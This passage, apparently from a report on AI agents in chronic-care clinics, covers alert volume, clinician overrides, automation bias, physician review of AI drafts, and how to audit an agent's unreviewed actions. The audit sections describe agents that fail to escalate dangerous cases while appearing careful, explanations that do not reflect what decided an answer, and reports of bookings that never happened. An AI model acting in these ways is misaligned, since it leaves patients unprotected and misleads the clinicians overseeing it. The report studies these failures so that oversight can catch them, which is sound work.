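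The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that specificity stays the same in healthier patients. More of their readings are plainly normal, and these are easy to leave unflagged. The consistency test gives slight evidence of this, since Sentinel rated only 10.4% of its results urgent or an emergency, compared with 33.2% in the main sample. A system with a specificity of 85.7% should flag about 14% of readings even when none needs action. But the test used only 100 readings, so the gap between 10.4% and 14% could be chance. A clinic should measure the flag rate on its own patients before it decides how many nurses to hire.

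### Ways to reduce the load

Clinics can reduce alerts with methods that don't require a language model, and can combine these methods with one. Each method removes some useful information along with the noise.

| Method | What it may hide | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Group a patient's alerts into one item | One dangerous reading among several minor ones | Rank the item by its most severe alert and send it at once if that alert is urgent |
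| Compare readings with the patient's own baseline | A value that has been dangerous for months, or a slow decline | Keep an absolute limit as well |
| Suppress repeats of a known problem | A problem that gets worse, or a treatment that stops | End the suppression when its reason no longer applies |
| Sort alerts into severity tiers | A serious case in a low tier | Have a clinician check a sample from the low tiers |

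Grouping reduced the Rotterdam nurses' 3,646 alerts to 2,101 items, a fall of 42%. It can also make a pattern easier to see. In the heart failure pilot, an unstable patient could trigger separate alerts for weight gain, breathlessness and swelling, which are more worrying together than alone. But if the clinic sends grouped alerts only at the end of the day, an alert for a glucose of 50 mg/dL at nine in the morning may wait until evening.

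A personal baseline adjusts the threshold to what is normal for the patient. The version in Kim and colleagues' comparison flagged readings that were too many standard deviations from the patient's average over the previous 30 days. A standard deviation reflects how much the patient's readings usually vary. If a man's systolic pressure averages 178 with a standard deviation of 8, a reading of 184 is only 0.75 standard deviations above his average, so the software does not flag it. This helps explain why the method missed 85 of the 104 readings that needed action.

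Comparing patients with a moving average can also miss slow changes. Suppose a woman with heart failure gains weight steadily for 30 days. Her latest weight will be about 1.7 standard deviations above her 30-day average whether she gains 100 or 300 grams a day, because a faster gain also increases the standard deviation. Software with a cutoff of two standard deviations won't flag her, even after a gain of 3 kg or 9 kg. The faster gain would probably trigger an alert in the first few days, but the slower one might not stand out from ordinary daily variation. Comparing each reading with a fixed reference, such as her weight when she left hospital, would catch both.

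Clinics that monitor implanted heart devices often suppress repeat alerts. *Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming* found about three transmissions per patient a month, or 3,000 for a clinic with 1,000 patients, and suggests reprogramming devices to stop sending known events that need no action. *Sane Approach* describes a clinic that significantly reduced alert transmissions within a year by adjusting its alert settings. It gives the example of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, in patients who already take a blood thinner. Another alert about the same rhythm adds little unless the patient has stopped taking the drug. Suppression should therefore depend on evidence that the patient still collects the prescription, and should expire unless someone renews the suppression.

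A repeat reading can also confirm an emergency. One of Sentinel's patients had a blood pressure of 227/103 and then 202/95, after many earlier systolic readings above 200. A simple rule that filters out repeats would have dropped the second reading. Sentinel concluded from it that the pressure was staying high rather than spiking briefly, and the clinicians also rated it an emergency.

Severity tiers help staff decide what to do first, but they reduce work only if the top tier stays small. Sentinel rated 56 of the 467 readings emergencies, and a majority of clinicians agreed on 23 of them. At that rate, 1,000 readings would produce about 120 cases with a one-hour deadline. Sentinel also rated some readings too low, putting 12 that needed action within a day into tiers where a clinician would look at them within two weeks or not at all.

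Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied how clinicians respond to tiered alerts during real visits. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, used a language model to check clinicians' notes as they worked. A green signal meant no concern, yellow offered optional advice, and red marked a possible safety problem that the clinician had to view before continuing. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made about 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards didn't differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the research.

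At first, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in more than a third of visits, about as often as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Their share fell to about a fifth after Penda introduced coaching and followed up with individual clinicians. A chronic care clinic that copies the three colours without the coaching may see less benefit. The clinic's task is also harder, because a nurse who receives a home reading has to reach the patient first, whereas Penda's clinicians saw each alert while the patient was still in the room.

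## Interpreting clinicians' overrides and approvals

When the physician answers the message about lisinopril, she decides one patient's dose, and the clinic will also want to learn from her decision. If clinicians keep rejecting the agent's proposals, the proposals may be poor, or the clinicians may be short of time or unsure how to carry them out. Approvals are just as hard to interpret, because a physician can approve a proposal without thinking about it.

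### How often clinicians override alerts

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta et al., 2026), a second design paper from Altitude, cites two ranges for how often clinicians override medication alerts, 46% to 96% and 49% to 96%. Both come from reviews of prescribing software, which interrupts a physician's drug order to warn of an allergy, an interaction or a wrong dose.

The 49% to 96% range for alert overrides comes from a 2006 review, which van der Sijs (2009) reprinted in her thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The review found 17 papers, but only nine gave override rates. The 49% matches the lowest rate at one Boston hospital for alerts about definite drug allergies, over five years in which overriding increased. The range leaves out alerts about serious overdoses, which physicians overrode only about a quarter of the time.

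The other range, 46.2% to 96.2%, comes from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies. These are the lowest and highest overall override rates among the studies, and rates for single types of alert vary much more. In one intensive care study, clinicians overrode about 2% of alerts about drugs for older patients and 97% of alerts about kidney function.

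Later studies also found high override rates. Clinicians in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an override rate of 92% for 7,098 interaction alerts in another hospital.

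### Whether the overrides were right

Some researchers have reviewed patients' records to judge whether each override was appropriate. Poly and colleagues found that the appropriate share ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies. Two studies of outpatient prescribing, the setting closest to chronic care, gave very different results.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 338 of 496 sampled overrides (68%) appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs, such as metformin, that need care in patients with weak kidneys. Clinicians overrode 78% of these alerts, and only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29%) were appropriate.

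If the samples were typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 19% of the interaction alerts (0.60 × 0.32) and 55% of the kidney alerts (0.78 × 0.71). That is almost a threefold difference, although clinicians overrode the kidney alerts only 30% more often. The samples probably weren't quite typical, since the primary care researchers chose the clinicians who overrode most often.

Many alerts should be overridden. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts from 2019 and 2020 for 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode. Only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so a physician who dismissed them all unread would rarely have missed a relevant one. But the usefulness of a given type of alert may differ between settings. Poly and colleagues found that most overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, whereas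 in the Saudi hospitals allergy alerts were among those that clinicians most often overrode inappropriately.

None of these studies involved an AI agent in chronic care. They measured overrides of prescribing alerts, in which a physician goes ahead with a drug she had already chosen. Overriding an agent's proposal to intensify treatment is a different kind of decision because it often leaves the treatment as it was, which may be therapeutic inertia.

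Singh and colleagues developed their ideas on a live chronic care platform but don't report its override rate. They estimate that a clinician with 200 patients would receive 400 to 600 recommendations a week. Many clinicians would probably answer quickly, because reviewing 500 recommendations at two minutes each would take almost 17 hours.

### Why the rate is ambiguous

Part of the problem is how overrides are defined. Van der Sijs counts an alert as overridden if the physician doesn't cancel or change the order. But one of the most common reasons physicians give for overriding is that they will monitor the patient. If an interaction warning prompts a physician to book a potassium test and she keeps the prescription, the alert has worked, but it is still counted as a failure.

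Overrides also rarely lead to harm that a different response would have prevented. In three studies that van der Sijs reviewed, patients had adverse events after 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts. Two of these studies also assessed whether the events were preventable. One found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none.

A falling override rate is hard to interpret. The agent's recommendations may have improved, or clinicians may have stopped reading them. The agent may also have stopped making difficult recommendations, leaving clinicians little to reject.

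### Five reasons for an override

Singh and colleagues sort overrides by their cause, because each cause calls for a different response from the system.

| Cause | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The patient has told her physician that she isn't taking her tablets, but the record doesn't show it | Add this kind of information to its description of the patient |
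| Clinical disagreement | An experienced physician rejects an SGLT2 inhibitor because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | Learn from the physician's choice and revise its recommendations |
| Workflow | The physician agrees but has no time to counsel the patient until next week | Leave the override out of its training data |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve heart failure drugs | Take the protocol into account |
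| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started an SGLT2 inhibitor and refers the patient to avoid the risk | Keep the recommendation and help the clinician carry it out |

Suppose five physicians decline to raise the lisinopril dose of the woman whose blood pressure averages 146, each for one of these reasons. A system that records only "declined" would count all five as opposed to the increase, although only one physician thought it was wrong.

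The clinic needs to count workflow overrides, even though the system may learn nothing about drugs from them. A physician who puts off the same conversation every week leaves the patient untreated, whether or not she agrees with the recommendation. The stall clock will eventually flag the delay, and many such overrides suggest that the clinic should change its appointments.

Singh and colleagues' example of clinical disagreement is debatable. SGLT2 inhibitors don't usually raise potassium, so a level of 5.6 needs attention but isn't an obvious reason to refuse the drug. Even an experienced physician's objection can be mistaken, but the proposed system would give it full weight.

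### Suppression bias

Singh and colleagues use the term "suppression bias" for the loss of correct but difficult recommendations because clinicians lack the skill to follow them. In their example, an agent recommends that primary care doctors start an SGLT2 inhibitor in patients with heart failure. The drug reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%, but 35 of 50 doctors decline because they aren't confident about starting it. An agent that learns from the majority learns to prefer referral to a cardiologist and stops recommending the drug. Patients then wait for a cardiologist, although their own doctors, with some support, could have treated them.

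The proposed remedy is to give more weight to capable clinicians. Each clinician has a capability score κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, and the weight of a response is

β = β₀ + β₁κ

where β₀ is the weight everyone receives and β₁ sets how much capability adds. Singh and colleagues give the 35 doctors a capability of about 0.2. The table assumes 0.9 for the other 15 and treats each response as a weighted vote, which simplifies the method slightly.

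| β₀ | β₁ | Total weight of the 35 who decline | Total weight of the 15 who accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 35 | 15 | The agent drops the drug |
| 1 | 2 | 49 | 42 | The agent drops the drug |
| 1 | 5 | 70 | 82.5 | The agent keeps recommending it |

Singh and colleagues describe their framework as robust to suppression bias by construction, but in this example it works only if β₁ is more than about three times β₀, and they don't propose values for either.

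Clinics faced a similar problem before AI agents. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) studied whether a Dutch hospital could safely turn off drug interaction alerts that physicians kept overriding. This proved problematic, partly because physicians differed in their knowledge of drugs, so an alert that is redundant for a cardiologist may be the only warning a junior surgeon gets.

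Once an agent stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept it, so the agent gets no evidence that dropping it was a mistake. The override rate also falls, which makes the system seem to be working better. Singh and colleagues therefore want clinics to occasionally reintroduce some suppressed recommendations, compare the agent's output with guidelines, and keep a list of what the agent has stopped recommending.

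### The risk of penalising justified dissent

Clinicians don't usually say why they override a recommendation, so the system has to infer the reason. Singh and colleagues would use four kinds of evidence: what the clinician did instead, her past overrides, how capable colleagues respond to the same recommendation, and any reason she gives. If she regularly declines one kind of drug that 85% of capable colleagues accept, the system would lean towards attributing her overrides to a lack of skill.

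Stated reasons would help, but clinicians often don't give them. In the Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no recorded reason. A nurse practitioner may also hesitate to select "not comfortable initiating", one of the options Singh and colleagues suggest, if her supervisor can see it. Their design includes a dashboard that shows supervisors where each clinician's capability is low.

Singh and colleagues handle the uncertainty by assigning each override a probability for every category. An override might count as 60% lack of skill and 40% clinical disagreement. They acknowledge that these estimates will be noisy when a clinic has little data, and that they haven't shown the whole system would settle on stable answers.

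A more serious problem is that the system scores clinicians' capability by how well its current model of good treatment predicts their responses. Suppose a geriatrician repeatedly declines to intensify blood pressure treatment in frail patients who have fallen, while most of her colleagues approve. The model predicts approval, so her score drops each time she declines. The system then gives her refusals less weight, although she may be the only one who is right.

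Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the model against patients' outcomes. If the actions it rates highest go with worse results in cases set aside for testing, the developers reject and retrain the model. This check could vindicate the geriatrician if her patients fall less often than her colleagues' patients. But the records may not show falls that don't lead to a hospital visit, and her patients may differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that outcome data miss things such as functional decline, and that separating a treatment's effect from other differences between patients requires specialised methods, which they don't develop.

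The weighting could also strengthen prejudice. If highly rated clinicians treat minority patients less aggressively without a medical reason, the agent will learn this pattern faster than it would with equal weights. The framework has no safeguard against this, and Singh and colleagues think it needs one before anyone deploys it at scale.

They also split capability into the ability to carry out a treatment and "alignment", meaning whether a clinician's habits favour patients' outcomes over billable visits. For clinicians with low alignment, the system would present evidence linking the recommendation to the outcome targets in the clinic's payment contract. That could be a good way to counter needless referrals. But a contract like ACCESS can reward a clinic for stopping at partial improvement, and a physician who resists that incentive shouldn't lose influence for it.

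No published results yet show whether the framework works. The ideas come from a single platform, and Singh and colleagues say validation is under way. Until it is complete, a clinic could use the five categories to ask better questions about overrides, but it shouldn't use an inferred capability score to judge its staff. Before giving less weight to a clinician's refusals, the clinic could have an independent physician read a sample of them.

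### Approvals can be uninformative too

Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without critically evaluating them. Her acceptances look like agreement, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the recommendations are good.

A clinician's acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether she catches an agent's errors. Suppose the agent makes 500 recommendations and 25 of them are wrong. A clinician who declines exactly those 25 has an acceptance rate of 95%. Another who declines 25 at random has the same rate but, on average, approves about 24 of the 25 errors.

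The capability score can't easily distinguish these clinicians either. A clinician who approves whatever the agent ranks highest is very predictable, and the method treats predictability as a sign of capability. Singh and colleagues' method would detect the problem later, when the data show that her approvals aren't associated with better outcomes. In the first weeks of a deployment there are no outcomes to compare, so her approvals count as much as anyone's and reinforce whatever the agent already recommends. HetMedAgent's moving threshold has the same weakness, since every approval allows the agent to escalate less.

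### Experiments on automation bias

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, designed a randomised trial to measure how much physicians are misled by wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians worked in Pakistan, had training in AI, and took part between June and August 2025. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. The researchers planted errors in the AI's advice on three of the six cases for one group, while the other group received advice without planted errors.

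The newsletter AI-Rx reports an average diagnostic accuracy of 73.3% with the planted errors and 84.9% without them. It gives the drop as 14 percentage points, though the two averages differ by 11.6, perhaps because the researchers adjusted the comparison statistically. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower.

AI-Rx attributes the drop to exposure to AI, but both groups used AI, so the trial shows the harm from errors in the advice and can't show whether physicians would have done better without AI. The advice also contained errors in half the cases, far more than a clinic would tolerate. Rarer errors would do less total harm, but physicians might be less alert to each one.

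In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI's estimate led them to change their minds about whether the percentage was above 25%. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

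The researchers found automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or the expert had already made a mistake. To measure how often its physicians yield to bad advice, a clinic should calculate the rate using only cases where the physician was right at first and the agent was wrong. Time pressure left the rate at about 7% but made the resulting errors larger.

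Explaining a recommendation doesn't reliably protect against this. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. It also describes a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. To remedy low confidence, Singh and colleagues would have their agent tell a hesitant nurse practitioner that the patient's kidney function and potassium are within range, that the drug is safe to start, and when to repeat the blood test. This message would help her when the recommendation is right, but it could also lead her to dismiss a justified doubt.

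Loss of skill develops more slowly than automation bias. A nurse who lets an agent interpret every home reading may get worse at interpreting them herself, and so become less able to catch its mistakes. An experiment with six cases can't detect this. Researchers would have to test the same clinicians repeatedly over months or years, without AI during the tests, and compare them with colleagues who hadn't used it.

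### When physicians edit an AI's work

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at Google tested g-AMIE, an AI system whose work a physician reviews after its conversation with the patient. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text but isn't allowed to give personal medical advice. It then drafts a medical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and a plan. A physician edits the drafts and decides whether to send the message or follow up with the patient directly. This is prior approval, because the patient gets no advice until the physician approves it.

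Actors played the patients in 60 invented scenarios. For comparison, less experienced physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same rules. The reviewing physicians didn't know who had produced each draft, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient.

The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, but independent physicians rated the reviewers' decision appropriate in only half of them. The physicians who disagreed mostly thought the notes needed different edits.

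Edits to g-AMIE's drafts improved the diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened it in 13. Edits to the human groups' drafts improved it in 17% to 20% of scenarios. One reason for the difference may be that g-AMIE's drafts left less room for improvement, since its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios.

The reviewers did better at correcting details that g-AMIE had made up or recalled incorrectly, and Vedadi and colleagues say they did so consistently. Such errors can affect the diagnosis. In one case, g-AMIE missed pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder less likely. Reviewers may therefore be more useful for checking a draft against what the patient said than for reworking a diagnosis.

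These results have limitations. Reviewers and raters may have wanted different things from a note, since some edits served billing or made the text shorter. In interviews, the reviewers said they had too few ways to contact the patient or escalate care, so they may have approved some messages for lack of a better option. The results also may not apply to chronic care, because diagnosing a new complaint differs from adjusting treatment for a patient whom the physician has known for years.

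Trials without this kind of review show a similar pattern. According to *AI Consilium*, physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient management than those who didn't, but they took longer and didn't necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone. Adding a physician doesn't guarantee a better decision than the AI alone would make, so a clinic has to measure whether its own reviewers improve decisions.

### Checking the quality of review

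Four checks can help a clinic find out whether its clinicians are really reviewing the agent's proposals.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | That a clinician approved a proposal too fast to have read it | That a longer review involved any thought |
| Seeded test cases | What share of known errors a clinician catches | Whether she catches errors that nobody thought to plant |
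| Blinded second review | How often another clinician would decide differently | Which of the two is right |
| Modification rate by clinician | Who responds differently from colleagues | Whether the reason is carelessness, skill or different patients |

Software can easily record review time. The clinic should also record whether the clinician opened the information the decision depends on, such as the latest potassium result. Clinicians could easily get around a fixed minimum time by leaving the window open. Long reviews can also reflect a badly written handover, as Vedadi and colleagues suspected when g-AMIE's wordy notes took longer to review than notes written by people.

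A seeded test case is a proposal with a deliberate error that the clinic places among the real ones, such as a recommendation of metformin for an invented patient whose kidneys are failing. The software must block the order if the clinician approves it. The clinic can use the share of these errors that a clinician catches to estimate *c* in the rule for when review is worthwhile, instead of guessing.

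The estimate needs more cases than a clinic might expect. If a clinician catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. If 1% of her 500 weekly proposals are tests, she will see 20 in a month and 100 in about five months. The clinic could get the estimate sooner by planting more errors, but she would then expect them and read more carefully than usual. Clinicians should know that the clinic uses test cases, but not which ones they are.

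In a blinded second review, another clinician works from the same record without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first clinician's decision. Without blinding, the second reviewer may also be swayed by the recommendation, as may have happened in the reassessment of Sentinel's apparent false alarms. A third clinician can settle disagreements, but reviewers may disagree as often as Sentinel's raters did, so one disagreement is weak evidence of a careless review.

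Modification rates are easy to misuse. In the study of kidney alerts, the 25 clinicians who overrode most often dismissed 95% of them, compared with 79% for the rest. Yet the other clinicians' overrides were only slightly more likely to be appropriate. A clinic that retrained only those 25 would have missed most of the problem. The rate is more useful for choosing whose decisions to examine, and the clinic should compare clinicians only on similar recommendations for similar patients.

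To check whether a clinician is losing skill, the clinic can hide the agent's recommendation in a small random sample of non-urgent cases until she has made her own decision. She can then change her answer after seeing the recommendation, as the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* could. An independent clinician judges her first answers to assess how well she decides alone, and any changes show whether the agent corrects her mistakes or introduces new ones. If her first answers get worse over a year while her final answers stay as good, she is becoming more dependent on the agent and will be less able to notice when it is wrong.

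## Auditing actions that no clinician reviewed

Seeded test cases and second reviews can reveal problems only in cases that reached a clinician. If an agent fails to escalate a case when it should, no clinician has the chance to override that decision, and the case stays in a log among thousands of harmless reminders. To find missed escalations, a clinic has to audit the work the agent did alone.

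An agent can have a low error rate on the cases it handles alone and still miss a large share of the cases that need a clinician. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases alone in a month, and 20 of them should have gone to a clinician. Its decision not to escalate is right in 99.8% of the 10,000 cases. But if it correctly escalates only 30 others that month, it misses 20 of the 50 cases that need a clinician, or 40%.

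In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in five small open models. They wrote 40 healthcare scenarios and varied each one so that information was missing, outdated or contradictory, or a warning sign arrived late. The best model chose an acceptable action in 97% of the episodes with complete, clear information, yet it missed 32% of the required escalations. The worst model missed 97% of the required escalations. These figures can't predict how often agents would miss escalations in a clinic, because the episodes were synthetic, one researcher set the correct answers without clinicians, and larger models may do better.

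Some missed escalations looked like careful work because the agent asked for more information instead. One model did this in 70% of the episodes it should have escalated. An auditor who samples only completed actions would overlook these cases, along with any in which the agent did nothing. The clinic should therefore sample from everything the agent handled, including the questions it asked and the readings it did not act on.

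Auditors also need to read whole episodes. Suppose an agent reminds a woman to take her lisinopril, she replies that she feels dizzy, and the agent offers her a visit next month. The reminder is correct and the booking goes through, but no clinician learns of her dizziness. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026), a survey of research on validating agents, argues that failures often arise from how an agent's parts work together, so testing each part can't establish that the whole workflow is safe.

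### What each record must hold

An auditor has to reconstruct the information the agent had when it acted, because the patient's chart may have changed since. The example in the table is an insulin increase within limits that a physician approved in advance.

| Record | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Data the agent saw, and when | Fasting glucose of 168, 171 and 165 mg/dL, read at 7:02 a.m. | To distinguish a poor decision from a sound one based on old data |
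| Proposed action | Raise insulin from 20 to 22 units | To judge the agent's choice |
| Executed action | Instruction for 22 units delivered at 7:04 a.m. | To detect a change, a block or a failed delivery |
| Trigger values | Increase of 10% (limit 20%), confidence 94% (threshold 90%), typical patient, no stall | To see how close the case came to escalation |
| Versions | Model, instructions, dosing rule and patient's protocol | To find other actions with the same fault |
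| Clinician's reply | None requested | To avoid mistaking silence for approval |
| Later outcome | Fasting glucose of 142 after a week, no emergency visit within 30 days | To find harm that appeared later |

The software that carries out an action should write the record of it, so the audit doesn't depend on the agent's account. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski et al., 2026), a test of agents in simulated healthcare software, similarly scores each attempt from what the simulator saved. If an agent reports that it booked a potassium test but the booking failed, the saved record will contain no test.

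Version numbers are useful only if the agent can't change between versions. Dinc and Ardic warn that continuous adaptation without oversight makes an agent's behaviour harder to reproduce and complicates accountability. They want clinics to log the agent's self-checks and link them to a predefined policy for updates.

With records like these, software can check every case for doses above the limit, messages sent outside permitted hours, and patients who passed the stall deadline without a clinician being told. Auditors can then reserve sampling for errors that take judgement to recognise.

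### Why the agent's explanation isn't enough

An agent can describe a danger correctly and still fail to act on it. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the warning sign often appeared in the models' written reasons for cases they hadn't escalated. An auditor who read only the reasons might have concluded that the models had handled these cases well.

A language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what determined its answer, or that contains a false statement. To check the statement "Her kidney function is normal", an auditor needs the test result and its date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software developers, counts an explanation as evidence only if it makes such a check possible. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving clinicians a short trace of the inputs, evidence and constraints the agent checked, instead of a persuasive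 rationale.

Some developers don't use the language model to make decisions. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) presents Decision2Care, an agent for emergency departments and intensive care that doesn't generate its decisions as text. Its developers criticise earlier agents for not recording the options they considered in a form that others can measure and re-run. Atman Health, which is building a heart failure agent, uses fixed rules for clinical decisions. According to Hodson (2026), in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*, the system records the logic, evidence and hazard class behind each recommendation. These are the company's own claims, and a rule may be wrong for a patient even if an auditor can read it.

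### Choosing which cases to review

| Method | What it finds best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The overall error rate, including errors nobody expected | Rare errors |
| Risk-weighted sampling | Errors in actions the clinic already considers dangerous | Errors in actions it wrongly considers safe |
| Review after a bad outcome | Errors that may have harmed someone | Errors that haven't yet caused harm, or harm the clinic doesn't hear about |
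| Running in parallel without acting | Errors before they can reach a patient | How patients and staff respond once the agent acts |

Random sampling is the simplest way to estimate an error rate, but it can easily miss rare errors. If a clinic reviews a random 5% of 10,000 actions containing 20 errors, it will find one error on average. The chance that it finds none is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

The clinic can improve its chances by reviewing more of the riskier actions, such as insulin changes and cases just inside the confidence threshold. Suppose it rates 1,000 of the actions as riskier. It could keep the total at 500 reviews by checking 350 of those and 150 of the other 9,000.

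| Where the 20 errors are | Random: average found | Random: chance of finding none | Risk-weighted: average found | Risk-weighted: chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 among the riskier actions, 5 among the others | 1.0 | 36% | 5.3 | 0.1% |
| All 20 among the others | 1.0 | 36% | 0.3 | 71% |

How well risk weighting works therefore depends on how well the clinic knows where the agent tends to fail. Errors the agent makes with high confidence are a particular problem, because they won't be near the confidence threshold. The clinic should select some of the actions it reviews completely at random.

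A clinic that samples riskier actions more heavily has to correct for this when it estimates the overall error rate. Suppose it audits 350 of 1,000 riskier actions and finds five errors, then audits 150 of the other 9,000 and finds one. Each of the five errors represents about three (1,000 ÷ 350), while the single error represents 60 (9,000 ÷ 150). The estimate is therefore about 74 errors in 10,000 actions. Because most of that total comes from one case, the clinic should review more of the lower-risk actions before relying on the estimate.

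A review after an emergency visit, a fall or a hospital admission focuses on errors that may have caused harm. If an agent makes 20 errors and 2 lead to emergency visits, a random 5% sample has only about a 10% chance of including either of those 2. A clinic that reviews what the agent did before each emergency visit can find both, provided it learns of the visits. Patients may go to another hospital, so the agent should ask them about recent emergency care. A reasonable decision can look careless to a reviewer who knows the outcome, so the clinic should mix in similar patients who had no emergency and hide the outcomes from the reviewer at first.

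Before an agent acts, the clinic can run it on live cases while clinicians treat the patients as usual. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent deployment. The software logs its outputs but doesn't show them to anyone making decisions. The clinic can then compare the agent's output in every case with what a clinician did, estimate how many alerts to expect, and check whether the agent does worse for some groups of patients.

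Poursoltan and colleagues point out that silent deployment can't establish whether the agent improves care. It also tests sequences of decisions poorly. If the agent would have raised a dose on Monday but the physician didn't, Tuesday's readings reflect the physician's choice, and nobody learns what the agent would have done next had the dose been raised.

When an agent and a clinician disagree, the clinician may be the one who is wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and people both extracted hospital quality measures from records, and human error explained nearly half of the discrepancies. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with their clinicians' ratings when two physicians reassessed Sentinel's apparent false alarms. An audit therefore needs someone to settle disagreements.

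### How much a clean audit proves

If a clinic reviews 250 randomly selected actions and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, the 95% upper confidence bound. At that rate, a sample of 250 would contain no serious errors about 5% of the time (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). When a sample contains no serious errors, dividing three by the number of actions reviewed gives approximately this bound.

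| Serious errors found | Reviews | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 250 | 1.9% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 2,995 | 0.1% |

To show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, a clinic needs to review about 3,000 actions and find no errors. At five minutes per review, that takes 250 hours, or more than eight weeks for a clinic with 30 hours of reviewer time a week. A company that pools audits from many clinics could realistically meet this standard, but a single practice would struggle to.

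These figures assume that the auditor recognises every serious error. If she recognises only 70% of them, 250 clean reviews leave an upper bound of about 1.7% on the serious error rate, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,300 clean reviews.

The figures also hold only if the reviews are independent. If the 250 actions come from only 25 patients, one unusual patient can affect ten reviews, and the sample contains much less information than 250 independent reviews would. Zheng and colleagues accounted for this when they tested the models on 320 episodes. Each scenario appeared in ten versions, so their statistics treated the episodes as 32 independent scenarios.

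Small subgroups need their own samples. To get the same 1.2% bound for dialysis patients, the clinic would need 250 clean reviews from that group alone.

### When an old audit stops applying

An audit applies to the system and the patients that the clinic tested. *READY or Not* (2026), which uses clinical audit as its example, proposes choosing the rule for human review, freezing it, and then testing it statistically. If the clinic changes the rule afterwards, its earlier reviews no longer count in full.

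Suppose the agent passes 2,000 reviews without a serious error, the supplier updates the model, and the next 200 reviews also find none. Pooling all 2,200 reviews gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the serious error rate, but this is justified only if the update did not change that rate. The 200 reviews of the new version alone give an upper bound of 1.5%.

The clinic can learn more from the old cases by replaying them through the new version of the agent. If the new version makes the same decision in 1,940 of the 2,000 cases, reviewers need to read only the other 60. This works only if each record holds the data the agent originally received. A replay can't show how a conversation would have continued after a different question, so the clinic still needs a new random sample.

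| Change | What the clinic should repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or instructions | Replay old cases, review the changed decisions, and start a new sample |
| Looser threshold or dose limit | Review the cases that now run without a clinician |
| New patient group | Run the agent silently in that group, then sample it separately |
| New device or data source | Check that the agent reads the new data correctly, then sample live cases |
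| No known change | Continue a small random sample, because patients and workflows change gradually |

Researchers have paid little attention to how long evidence about an agent stays valid. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 were mainly about how agents behave and only 14 were about validity over time. These counts do not reflect the papers' quality.

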